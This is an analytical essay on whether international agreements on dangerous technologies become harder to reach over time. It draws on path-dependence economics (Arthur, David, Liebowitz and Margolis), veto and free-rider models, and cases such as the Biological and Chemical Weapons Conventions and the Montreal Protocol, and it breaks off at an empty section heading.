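# Lock-in and lock-out in long-run international risk reduction: do agreements on dangerous technology get harder with time?

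## The question and the terms it needs

International risk reduction is the effort of states to lower, by agreement, the danger a technology poses to them and others. The best-known results are treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but governments also make informal accords and set up bodies that inspect or advise. A *negotiated arrangement* is a treaty, informal accord or institution through which actors agree to limit, share or supervise a technology.

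*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly cause the loss of a tenth or more of the world's population, and an existential risk as one that could plausibly cause human extinction or drastically and permanently curtail society's progress. Rhodes and Kemp find that existing law includes treaties on nuclear weapons and climate change, which they judge mostly inadequate, and almost nothing on solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight.

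One worry about such arrangements is that they become harder to reach over time. Suppose four governments can build a certain weapon today, and in forty years thirty governments can, along with some companies and a few skilled individuals. A treaty that the four could have signed may then be impossible, perhaps permanently. This worry combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

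### The claim in a form that could fail

In testable form, the claim is that, holding the danger constant, the chance of reaching an adequate arrangement falls as the number of capable states, capable non-state actors or dangerous technologies rises. A *capable actor* is a state, firm, group or person able to build or use the technology. An arrangement is *adequate* if it restrains enough of the capable actors to lower the risk substantially, which excludes a treaty that everyone signs because it imposes no obligations.

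The question includes the phrase "holding the danger constant" because more actors usually mean more danger. If each of n actors independently runs a risk q of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 1%, the total risk is about 4.9% for five actors and about 39.5% for fifty. Greater danger gives governments a stronger motive to agree, so a raw comparison of early and late negotiations would mix the effect of that motive with the effect of any obstacles the extra actors create.

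Under this claim, time matters only so far as the number of actors with the technology grows, which it often does. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, traces the spread of nuclear power from a handful of countries in the 1950s to 32 countries with reactors by 2024. But a state can abandon a programme, and a technology can stay so expensive that few actors ever acquire it. In those cases, time would not make agreement harder through this channel.

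The numbers also affect agreements differently, and an argument about one does not apply to the others. When more states have the capability, an arrangement needs the consent of more governments. This is usually expected to create more potential *hold-outs*, actors whose refusal blocks an agreement or makes it ineffective. It is also expected to worsen the *collective action problem*, in which all would gain from restraint but each gains more by leaving it to others. Rabitz gives a reason to doubt this expectation for technology. When only a few states have the capability, they get the benefits while others bear much of the risk, so the two groups want opposite rules. Spreading the capability may then bring their preferences closer together.

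Firms, terrorist groups and individuals seldom take part in international negotiations. States have to control them at home, so an agreement among governments is only as effective as their ability to do so. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 addresses this problem for the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to non-state actors. The remedies become much more intrusive as smaller actors become capable of causing serious harm. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) cites an extreme position from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that unknown threats from new technologies give a strong reason for a world government and for unprecedented surveillance of individual citizens.

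A growing number of dangerous technologies would be a burden even if the states and non-state actors stayed the same. Each new technology needs its own definitions, experts and methods of verification, and diplomats have limited time. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* accepts that each technology "demands a tailored solution" but finds enough in common among them to recommend standing international frameworks, so that governments don't have to start from scratch each time. If such frameworks work, having more technologies is less likely to mean having fewer adequate arrangements. They are not in place now. Rhodes and Kemp describe a patchwork of institutions with different members and mandates, and no central body with the power to coordinate responses to catastrophic risks or to foresee them.

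### Lock-in and lock-out

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that has become very hard to change. A technology is locked in when industries, armies, laboratories and habits have developed around it, so that giving it up would mean giving up much else. Rules are locked in when governments and firms have adapted to them so far that replacing them would cause more disruption than most parties will accept, even if better rules are available. Rabitz uses "sociotechnical lock-in" for both, since technologies and institutions tend to entrench each other. When judging agreements, it is better to specify which is locked in, because a technology can be entrenched while its rules are still easy to change. Entrenched rules can also be beneficial. The prohibitions on chemical and biological weapons, for example, protect people partly because they are hard to abandon.

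*Lock-out* occurs when an arrangement that was once attainable no longer is, because conditions have changed. A passing quarrel or a bad negotiating team does not count as such a change. Most disputes over the term will be about whether the arrangement was ever attainable. A proposal that governments rejected soon after an invention may have been a missed chance or hopeless from the start, and the historical record of the rejection looks much the same either way. Calling such a case a lock-out therefore involves a counterfactual claim about what those governments would have accepted.

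Lock-in can cause lock-out, as when a weapon becomes so central to several countries' defence that they will no longer consider a ban they might once have signed. Lock-out can also happen without lock-in. The spread of a cheap laboratory technique, for example, might put an agreement out of reach even though no one has built an industry on it. Both are instances of *path dependence*, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present conditions. One common source is *increasing returns*, a process in which each step along a path makes the next step on the same path more attractive.

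Scholars of technology and institutions use "lock-in" freely, but "lock-in and lock-out" is not an established pair of terms. The idea of lock-out appears more often than the word. Rabitz, for example, writes of gains from cooperation that early action could capture but that might later become unavailable.

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for something much bigger, the freezing of a civilisation's values or political regime. Aird (2021), in *Politics, Policy, and Security from a Broad Longtermist Perspective*, borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's notion of a civilisation that survives but is "locked into a terrible form", for example under a stable worldwide totalitarian government. A world with entrenched nuclear arsenals can still be free to change its laws, rulers and morals. The two senses are linked in one respect, because a world government strong enough to prevent every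 lock-out might be impossible to remove.

### What delay costs

Suppose a technology carries a constant probability p of catastrophe each year, and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, the chance of getting through t years is (1 − p)^t, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is

1 − (1 − p)^t.

At 0.2% a year, the cumulative risk is about 9.5% over 50 years and about 63% over 500. A government that expects to hold office for five years faces a risk of only about 1% in that time, so it will usually put more urgent problems first.

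The same formula can be used to compare the harm from delay with the harm from lock-out. Suppose an arrangement cuts the yearly risk tenfold, from 0.2% to 0.02%. The risk over 500 years is about 9.5% if states adopt it at once, about 17% if they adopt it after 50 years, and 63% if they never adopt it. Most of the loss comes from never adopting the arrangement, so a fairly small chance of lock-out can outweigh a long delay. With these figures, bringing agreement forward by 50 years lowers the 500-year risk by about eight percentage points, while cutting the chance of permanent failure by 20 percentage points lowers it by about ten.

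The figures are illustrations, and they depend heavily on the assumption that p is constant and known. Suppose the yearly risk is either 0.01% or 0.39%, with even odds, so that the average is still 0.2%. Over 50 years the cumulative risk hardly changes, at about 9%. Over 500 years it is about 45% rather than 63%, because there is an even chance that the technology was never very dangerous. Estimates of cumulative risk over centuries are therefore much less reliable than estimates over decades, even when experts agree on the average yearly risk.

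Cumulative risk is a reason to act quickly, because unreduced danger adds up even if states could sign an adequate treaty in any year. But it is not evidence that agreement gets harder with time. The claim about numbers is a further reason for haste, and it needs its own evidence.

### State risks and transition risks

The formula fits some dangers but not others. Bostrom distinguished the two kinds in *Superintelligence* (2014), though Nick Beckstead had mentioned the idea in 2013, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A *transition risk*, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from passing into a new condition and arises once. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since without efforts to deflect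 them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029. Its clearest candidate for a transition risk is advanced artificial intelligence, where the danger begins with the transition and does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

With a state risk, there is always a reason to act soon, because each year under a good agreement is a year of lower risk. A late agreement still helps for the years that remain. With a transition risk, there is no such general reason to act soon. Postponing the transition is worthwhile only if people use the time to prepare. But an agreement meant to make the transition safe has to exist before anyone attempts it, so lock-out has a deadline, and a treaty that arrives a year late may be useless.

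Human inventions can create state risks as well as transition risks. A nuclear arsenal is a human invention, and the danger of its use accumulates for as long as the missiles stand ready. The same EA Forum entry therefore infers too quickly that most existential risk lies in transitions. It reasons that most existential risk comes from human activity, and it associates human invention with transition risks and nature with state risks. A transition can also happen more than once. If many laboratories or governments each attempt a dangerous step, the risk accumulates as it does over years, with the number of actors in place of t.

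Many choices involve both kinds of risk, and the advice then depends on their relative size. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, Bostrom considered fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable, largely because he judged the risk of remaining without advanced AI to be low compared with the risk of building it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist, and compares building advanced AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. On this basis, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Counting only these people matters a great deal because ordinary ageing and death are a very large state risk for them.

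### Who asks, and what might be said on the other side

Two groups of writers work on the question. Scholars of international relations start from the interests of states. Rabitz proposes a general theory of why early rules for a technology tend to be weak and later ones tend to repeat them. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, Rendall (2026) asks how governments came to adopt the atomic bomb and then could not give it up. In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) faults the liberal international order for maintaining the nuclear order and leaving the threat of nuclear war in place. Writers on existential risk and the long-term future start from how much humanity could lose. Aird, for instance, asks in a research agenda whether a change in the number of great powers would make coordination easier or harder, and leaves the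 answer open.

The question should stay open because there is a serious contrary hypothesis that, with the number of capable actors held constant, the chance of an adequate arrangement rises with time. Governments learn what a technology does and what it is worth, so they know what is at stake when they bargain. Accidents and near misses give them a shared fear. Inspectors gain instruments and experience, so rivals can trust promises that nobody could check before. If these gains are large enough, they could outweigh the difficulty that extra parties add, and a government that waited would get a better treaty than one that hurried.

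Within a year of the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986, states adopted two international agreements, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. This shows that fear can produce signatures quickly, but it is weaker evidence that fear can produce restraint, because both agreements deal with what happens once an accident has begun. Nathan and Hyams interviewed sixteen people who work on the governance of AI and biotechnology, including officials of the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several thought that disasters of some magnitude would have to happen before better systems were built. These interviews show how officials expect governments to behave, and the sample was small and recruited through the researchers' personal contacts. Even if the officials are right, their view offers little reassurance about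 technologies whose first disaster could leave no chance to build better systems.

The two conventions named at the outset support opposite conclusions. The Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972 and has no verification system. The Chemical Weapons Convention, concluded two decades later, has regular inspections and an organisation which, on Rhodes and Kemp's figures, employs about 500 people on a budget of around €70 million a year. This comparison favours waiting. But states also tried to add verification to the older convention, which is supported by a unit of three people, and the attempt failed in the early 2000s. Part of the reason may be that weapons and vaccine laboratories often use the same equipment. The case is at least consistent with the suspicion that states which settle early for weak rules find them hard to strengthen.

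Both hypotheses may hold, but at different stages of a technology's life. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a *dilemma of control*, in which a technology is easy to steer before its harms are known and hard to steer afterwards. If he was right, the best time for agreement is somewhere in the middle, and may be short. The better way to look for it is to measure how much restraint an agreement imposes, and on how many of the actors able to do the damage. Counting treaties will not locate it, because their number can grow while each requires little.

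## How early choices become hard to reverse

People often abandon old arrangements, so if states get stuck with weak early rules, or with no rules at all, something more than coming first must explain it. Economists have given the most exact account of how an early choice can bind later ones. They developed it for competing technologies, where the choices are numerous and fairly easy to model.

### Arthur's model of adoption

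In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it, and once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it. Nobody could have predicted the winning side from the drivers' preferences, and that side need not be the better one. Arthur was challenging the habit of explaining a technology's success by its superiority. A revised version of the paper came out in 1989.

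In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time. Each user must choose one on arrival and can never switch. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in an order that an observer can't predict. A user's payoff is their natural liking for the technology plus a bonus for every earlier user who chose it.

Suppose a B-leaning user would get 10 from A and 13 from B if nobody had yet adopted either, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. A-leaning users have the reverse preferences. At first everyone follows their own taste. But if 20 people have taken A and 13 have taken B when the next B-leaning user arrives, she would get 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 from A and 13 + 0.5 × 13 = 19.5 from B, so she takes A. The switching point is her natural preference divided by the bonus per adopter, here 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. *Arthur's model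 of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later exposition, gives the general form. Once A leads by more than 6, both types choose A, every choice widens the lead, and B is locked out.

Until that happens, A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings in a fair coin-tossing game. If a user who is exactly indifferent follows her own taste, the process ends when either technology leads by 7, which takes 49 users on average with these numbers. A's chance of winning is one half at the start, but rises to 10 in 14, or about 71%, once A leads by three. The three extra users may have come early only because their old machines broke down first.

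The model also shows that the subsidy needed to reverse a lead grows with the lead. When A's lead has just reached 7, a B-leaning user prefers A by only 0.5, so a subsidy of 1 for choosing B would change her choice. After a hundred more users choose A, the lead is 107 and a B-leaning user prefers A by 50.5, so the same subsidy would no longer be enough. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to work may overshoot and drive out the dominant technology instead. Collingridge's dilemma of control similarly holds that a technology becomes harder to control as it becomes established.

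This result depends on the bonus of 0.5 never running out. Arthur notes that if the gains from adoption level off, the two technologies can share the market indefinitely. With diminishing returns, an early lead corrects itself. Hydroelectric power, for instance, becomes more expensive as it spreads because builders use up the good dam sites, so later users are more likely to choose the alternatives. The users in Arthur's model also cannot wait, bargain or try to influence one another, whereas governments do all three. The model therefore shows that early accidents can have permanent effects, but whether they do in a given case depends on whether each step makes the next one more attractive.

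### The typewriter keyboard and its critics

The best-known real example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard, whose origins the economic historian Paul David traced in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter in the years after 1867 to stop its metal typebars from jamming, and the gunmaker Remington agreed to manufacture it in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned little more than 5,000 of these machines. Competitors soon offered designs that had no typebars to jam. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

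QWERTY won anyway, and David puts the turning point in the late 1880s, when touch typing appeared and typists learned it on Remington's layout. A typewriter was now worth more to an employer if trained typists already knew its layout, and typists did better to learn the layout that most offices had, so the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread. Typists were hard to retrain, but manufacturers could change a keyboard at little cost, so they fitted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, although the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

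David also argued that the industry had settled on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey in 1932, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* and found virtually nothing to support the view that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. If they are right, the keyboard shows that an early choice can last for a century, but not that anyone was worse off as a result.

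Their general objection is more important here. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence and illustrate them with the contest between the VHS and Beta formats for home video:

- In *first-degree* path dependence, the early choice persists and does no harm. VHS and Beta were equally good, say, and buyers merely had to settle on one.
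- In *second-degree* path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time. Beta might have developed into the better format after VHS had already won.
- In *third-degree* path dependence, the error is remediable. Buyers knew enough to choose better at the start, or they could switch today at a cost smaller than the gain, and they still don't.

They argue that only the third degree shows that a market has failed, and that it should be rare because a large avoidable loss gives people a reason to look for a better arrangement. If organising the switch would cost more than the switch would gain, then in their view no better alternative is available, because the costs of organising people are as real as any others.

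David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that this makes serious lock-in rare by definition. If everyone would gain from a move after paying all its costs, rational people would already have made it. In the more interesting cases, moving costs too much, and one should ask where the cost came from. Suppose a better standard would be worth 100 and switching to it now would cost 120. Staying put is then efficient, but the 120 is largely the cost of getting many people to move together, which nobody would have had to pay if the first choice had gone the other way. David also complained that his critics had ignored the economist Oliver Williamson's distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and remedies that need public authority.

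The critics have the stronger case on whether markets often make large avoidable mistakes. They removed much of the support for the most famous example, and David himself had presented it as an illustration that could not show how common such cases are. For agreements on dangerous technology, though, second-degree path dependence is troubling enough. Governments that signed a weak treaty before anyone understood the danger may have made no mistake, but their successors will be just as stuck with it. States also have no government above them to impose a remedy. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets, but added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

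### Why political arrangements may be stickier

David (1994) had already begun to extend the idea beyond technology in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*. He observes that shared experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone in charge. He also compares an organisation's codes and information channels to durable capital equipment. For example, a ministry that has learned to report its chemical stocks in one format has procedures that, like a specialised machine, work only with that format.

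In a 2000 article, the political scientist Paul Pierson made the best-known case for applying increasing returns to politics. His argument used four sources of such returns: set-up costs, learning, coordination effects and adaptive expectations. All four are easy to find in a treaty body. An inspectorate needs laboratories, staff and legal powers before its first inspection, and a replacement would have to pay for them again. Inspectors get better at applying the rules they have. Common definitions of a banned substance become more valuable as more customs services adopt them. The economic history encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* describes a similar coordination effect in railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a line when more of the connecting lines use it. Governments that expect a treaty to last will plan around it, which helps it to last.

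These effects strengthen an agreement's administration more reliably than its members' restraint. If a treaty limits a weapon, each new member may make the weapon more valuable to a state that stays outside, because fewer of its rivals now have it. Membership then gives decreasing returns in limiting the weapon, which is the treaty's purpose. The organisation that administers the treaty can therefore become permanent while states' commitment to the limits stays fragile.

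Pierson gave two further reasons why political paths should be harder to leave than economic ones. One is power. A dissatisfied customer can buy elsewhere, but political rules also bind people who dislike them, and those who benefit can use their power to protect their position. For example, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have held a veto since 1945. Abolishing it would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which cannot take effect unless all five ratify it.

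The other reason is weak competition. Badly run firms lose customers to better ones, but a poor treaty seldom has a rival, and its failings may go unnoticed until the disaster it should have prevented. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument relies on people who stand to profit from organising an escape from lock-in. A government that organises a better treaty bears much of the burden itself, while everyone benefits from the added safety.

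However, governments can impose sudden changes that markets cannot. On 3 September 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right, which was possible because the government had set the date and every driver had to obey. Governments can also end an agreement quickly, since many treaties let a member leave after a few months' notice. Political arrangements may therefore be harder to improve than market standards but still quite easy to destroy.

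### Increasing returns are not the whole story

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, has argued that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. If he is right, looking for increasing returns is not enough to detect it.

Arthur's own paper has an example that shows why increasing returns are not enough for early accidents to decide the outcome. Suppose all users are alike. A is worth 10 at the start and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B is worth 9 and gains 0.5. The first user takes A, which makes A still better for the second, and every later user takes it too. A wins whatever order the users arrive in, so it would be wrong to look for an early accident that explains the result. The outcome is still bad, because the thirtieth user gets 12.9 from A but would have got 23.5 from B if the other 29 had chosen it.

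Increasing returns are not necessary either. David (2000) points to a standard kind of market without them, in which people trade before prices have settled. Each trade changes who owns what, so the final distribution depends on the order of trades, even though no one could improve on the result without making someone worse off. Voting provides a simpler example. Suppose three governments rank three draft treaties in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and vote on them two at a time. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. C wins if they begin with A against B, but A wins if they begin with B against C. The outcome depends on the order of the votes, even though no draft becomes more attractive along the way.

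In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page also distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions, which many people confuse with it. Sensitivity to initial conditions is the property of chaotic systems in which a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different result. In a path-dependent process, events along the way also affect the result. For agreements, this means that a bad start need not decide the outcome, because later branching points may remain. The claim that an early chance will not return therefore needs evidence that the later branches have closed as well.

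### Why states that want reform still wait

Some later opportunities to change course stay open for years without anyone taking them. In *Institutional Suboptimality in World Politics*, Manulak asks why international institutions stay the same even when governments broadly agree that they work badly. He argues that reform requires many governments to invest effort at the same time, and each hesitates to start until it expects the others to start too.

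Suppose a reform is worth 10 to each government if enough of them negotiate seriously in the same year. A government that prepares for talks while the others stay away loses 4 in staff time and diplomatic favours, and one that waits neither gains nor loses. Preparing is worthwhile only if the chance that enough others will join exceeds 4 in 14, or about 29%. If every government puts that chance at 20%, preparing has an expected value of −1.2, and they all wait. If their estimate rises to 60%, the expected value becomes 4.4, and they all start work, even though the merits of the reform haven't changed. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. It differs from the collective action problem in that nobody gains by staying out when the others act.

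Manulak calls a date or event that raises the estimate a *temporal focal point*. His main example is the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which drew representatives of 178 countries and more than 100 heads of state or government. The environmental problems on the agenda had been building up for at least a decade, and the institutional solutions had been in circulation for at least five years. The year 1992 was chosen mainly because it marked twenty years since the UN's first major environmental conference, in Stockholm, and not because of a crisis. The process produced three environmental conventions. Manulak finds that over a third of the UN's global environmental treaties date from two bursts of two years each, in the early 1970s and the early 1990s.

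The clustering is good evidence that timing matters, but weaker evidence that focal points produce agreements that would otherwise have failed. Diplomats like to have a treaty ready to sign at a summit, so some of those agreements might have appeared a few years earlier or later without one. Anniversaries are also so common that a search will often find one near any treaty. Manulak offers his wider examples as illustrations because there is no complete list of institutional changes to test them against. A deadline doesn't guarantee a substantive agreement either. For example, the climate convention signed at Rio set no binding limits on emissions.

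Crises, like anniversaries, can focus governments' attention on a problem at the same time. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 drew attention to damage from chemicals that industry had been using for decades. Manulak argues that much of the effect of such events comes from making everyone look at an old problem at once. This refines the common view among officials that better rules have to wait for a disaster. If governments lack a shared moment to act, a conference date may partly substitute for a disaster, with far less harm. But if they lack the will to accept limits, neither is likely to produce more than a declaration. Crises also sometimes fail to coordinate governments at all. Manulak notes that the coronavirus pandemic of 2020 brought many calls for reform of international institutions but no large-scale change.

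### What lock-in preserves

These mechanisms do not favour bad outcomes. David (2000) describes lock-in as entry into a region that a system cannot leave without an outside shock, and says that the state inside it may be the best available, no worse than the others, or one that everybody would have preferred to avoid. The habits and investments that protect a good treaty also protect a weak one. A weak treaty can also last because the governments that might replace it are each waiting for the others to act first.

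The absence of an agreement can be just as durable. Where there are no rules, each government expects none, builds its programmes accordingly, and so has more to give up if talks start. This could happen with solar geoengineering, which existing law barely covers, if several states began large programmes before negotiating. Non-use could also become entrenched if governments got used to leaving the technology alone. Path dependence predicts that whichever pattern gets ahead will be harder to displace later, but it gives no general reason to expect that pattern to be the dangerous one.

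Even a weak treaty creates occasions when governments might all expect one another to act. Without a treaty there are fewer of them, because there is no secretariat, review conference or anniversary. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required its parties to meet 25 years after it entered into force and decide whether to extend it, which works much like a sunset clause. Manulak credits that anniversary with helping to generate the momentum for the treaty's indefinite extension. By making the existing bargain permanent, the parties also removed the next such deadline.

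## What happens when more states must agree

The waiting game that Manulak describes could stall talks among five governments or fifty, but other obstacles grow with the number of states involved. Talks take more work, more governments can refuse, and each has more opportunity to leave the burden to the rest. These effects grow at different rates, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### The work of bargaining

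Two states have one relationship to manage, nine have 36, and the 193 members of the United Nations have 18,528. In general, n states form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each state can pair with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. If every pair had to settle its differences separately, the work would grow roughly with the square of the number of states.

Diplomats avoid much of this work by forming groups. Downie's *Managing Complexity in International Negotiations* describes the December 2007 climate talks in Bali, which drew 191 states and nearly 10,000 people. It lists ten main coalitions, including the European Union, which then had 27 members, and a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. Ten coalitions make only 45 pairs, but grouping avoids less work than that number suggests because the members of each coalition must first agree among themselves. The developing countries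 were so diverse that individual members and sub-groups often intervened separately.

Each government also has to negotiate at home. Downie draws on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who used the term "win-set" for all the deals that a government's constituents would ratify. Governments can agree only on a deal that is in every one of their win-sets. Each new party can rule out some of the remaining deals, and it makes no new ones possible unless it brings something new to trade.

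Hazardous subjects make the overlap harder to find. In *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of a book on international talks about risk, Avenhaus and Sjoestedt (2009) observe that delegations that perceive a risk differently can fall into "pseudo-conflicts" and struggle to reach a common understanding of the issue. A larger conference is likely to contain more such differences. Downie allows that an extra party may also reduce uncertainty if it brings information about how the others will behave.

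On their own, bargaining costs mostly cause delay. Delay is most serious for a transition risk, where a late agreement may be useless.

### The power to refuse

Suppose a treaty takes effect only if every state accepts it, and each accepts with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all n states accept is 0.95^n, which is about 90% for two states and 63% for nine. It is about 10% for 44 states, the number that must ratify the nuclear test-ban treaty before it takes effect, and about 1 in 20,000 for all United Nations members.

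It is unrealistic to assume that states decide independently, because governments follow their allies, watch their rivals and respond to the same events. Suppose relations among the great powers are good or bad with even odds, and each state accepts with probability 0.999 in good times and 0.901 in bad times. The average is still 0.95, but the chance that all 44 accept rises to about 48%. Negotiators also rewrite drafts to win over doubters before asking anyone to sign. But a government that knows the treaty needs its consent may hold out for concessions even if it likes the treaty, and a longer list of required states gives more governments that opportunity. The formula is therefore a poor forecast for any particular treaty, but it shows how fragile a unanimity rule becomes if refusals are even partly unrelated.

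A reluctant state can also weaken a treaty without blocking it. *Risk in International Politics* (Stone 2009) considers newly discovered risks, on which governments so far spend nothing. The decisive government will not approve a programme it likes less than spending nothing. Suppose three governments would ideally spend 2, 6 and 10 on a joint programme, and each likes a proposal less the further it is from its ideal. The first government prefers anything below 4 to nothing, so unanimous consent limits the programme to 4. A majority vote would settle on 6. Under unanimity, each new member can lower the limit but cannot raise it.

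Stone argues that this is usual in international politics, where agreements need the consent of many states and of legislatures and interest groups within them. He adds that the same vetoes protect a high level of effort once it exists, as they have protected farm subsidies in rich countries. A large membership can therefore make a strong rule hard to adopt and, if states adopt it, hard to dismantle.

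Majority voting removes the individual veto. European Union members have agreed to be bound by such votes on many subjects, but few governments would let others outvote them on their own weapons. In most treaty negotiations, an outvoted state can decline to sign.

### The temptation to stay outside

An agreement is *self-enforcing* if, with no higher authority to enforce it, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Two economics papers, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) and *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993), work out how large such an agreement can be when countries share a polluted environment. A simplified version of their reasoning applies to any form of restraint that benefits everyone.

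Suppose that each state that restrains itself gives up c and provides a benefit of b to every state, including itself. No state will do this alone if c is greater than b, but all n states gain from doing it together if c is less than nb. Let b be 1 and c be 2.5, and suppose the states that sign a treaty then do whatever is best for them as a group.

- With two members, each member's restraint is worth 2 to the group and costs 2.5, so they do nothing.
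- With three members, each member's restraint is worth 3 to the group. All three restrain themselves, and each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5.
- If one of the three leaves, the other two stop, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. It therefore stays.
- A fourth state already gets 3 from outside. If it joined, it would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so it stays out.

The size of the stable group is the smallest whole number at or above c/b, which is three here. It doesn't depend on the total number of states, so three states sign whether the world has five states or 100. Their treaty produces 60% of the gain from full cooperation in a world of five states, but only 3% in a world of 100.

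The group also shrinks if restraint becomes more valuable. If b rises to 2, c/b falls to 1.25 and only two states sign. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes a related and "depressing" result, that cooperation is often harder to achieve when the gains from it are largest. Larger gains create a larger incentive to free-ride. Deterring this takes stiffer penalties, which are often not believable because they hurt the states that impose them. According to Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, economists have found small stable groups for a large set of assumptions about costs and benefits.

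If two patient rivals expect to deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of answering cheating with cheating may be enough to sustain full restraint. Barrett argues that this threat often fails with three or more states, because the parties can renegotiate. The states that are supposed to punish a violation would suffer from the punishment too, so they may prefer to settle, and a would-be violator can foresee this. On this account, the arrival of a third state makes an important difference, long before a conference becomes too large to manage.

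Not all economists accept the pessimistic result. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts it with a more optimistic thesis from cooperative game theory, in which all the states can form one stable coalition. The disagreement is largely about what the others do when one state leaves. With five states, full cooperation gives each 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A state that leaves gets 4 if the other four keep cooperating but 0 if they all stop, so it gains by leaving only if they continue. Barrett objects that the threat to stop is not credible, and in this example each of the four would give up 1.5 to punish the fifth.

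His objection is convincing for pollution, where four clean countries still benefit from one another's efforts, but it is weaker for some weapons. If a state disarms mainly because a particular rival has disarmed, it will probably rearm when that rival does, because rearming serves its own interest as well as punishing the rival. States are then less tempted to leave the agreement than in the pollution model.

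Treaty drafters can also make a collapse automatic by including a clause that brings the treaty into force only when enough states have joined. Most international environmental agreements contain such a clause, and Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice examine them in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*. If the treaty among five states needs all five, each gets 2.5 with the treaty and 0 without it, so none gains by staying out. This reduces free riding, but it also gives every state a veto. Hold-outs gain more power as the required number of states rises.

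Payments are another way to enlarge the group. In the example, a fourth member would bring the three existing members a total gain of 3, but would itself lose 1.5 by giving up its free ride. The three could pay it 1.5 and still gain 1.5 between them. But each original member would then do better to leave and let the others continue. Carraro and Siniscalco find that payments can bring in more countries, possibly all of them, but that expanding the group requires some form of commitment. States have to find that commitment among themselves because there is no authority above them.

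### New capability or a divided total

Going from five states to 100 weakens the agreement so much in the model because each new state adds as much capability to restrain as each original one did, which is a reasonable assumption for a spreading technology. The costs and benefits of each state's restraint stay at 2.5 and 1, and three states still sign, but the other 97 are unrestrained. An agreement that once covered most of the capability now covers very little, even if no original member has changed its mind.

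The number of states can also rise because existing states break up. Suppose the original five divide into 100 equal states with the same total population and capability. Each new state has a twentieth of its predecessor's capability, so the cost of its restraint, c, is 2.5 ÷ 20 = 0.125. Its restraint does a twentieth as much good in total, and each state receives a twentieth of its predecessor's share of that good because it has a twentieth of the population. The benefit to each state, b, is therefore 1 ÷ 400 = 0.0025. Since c/b is now 50, the stable group has 50 members. It covers half of the total capability and produces half of the possible gain, not far below the 60% that three states out of five achieved.

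In this second case, free riding gets only slightly worse, although 50 governments are harder to assemble than three. The severity of the free-rider problem therefore depends less on the number of states than on whether the newcomers add new danger or take over part of the danger that others already posed.

The spread of a technology usually falls somewhere between these cases and is uneven. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community. These members accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the main group of such chemicals, according to *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004). Many of the absent countries used so little that they hardly mattered at the time. But if a technology were so destructive that even a small programme could cause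 a catastrophe, a minor state outside the agreement might be as dangerous as a major one.

### Why large numbers may be manageable

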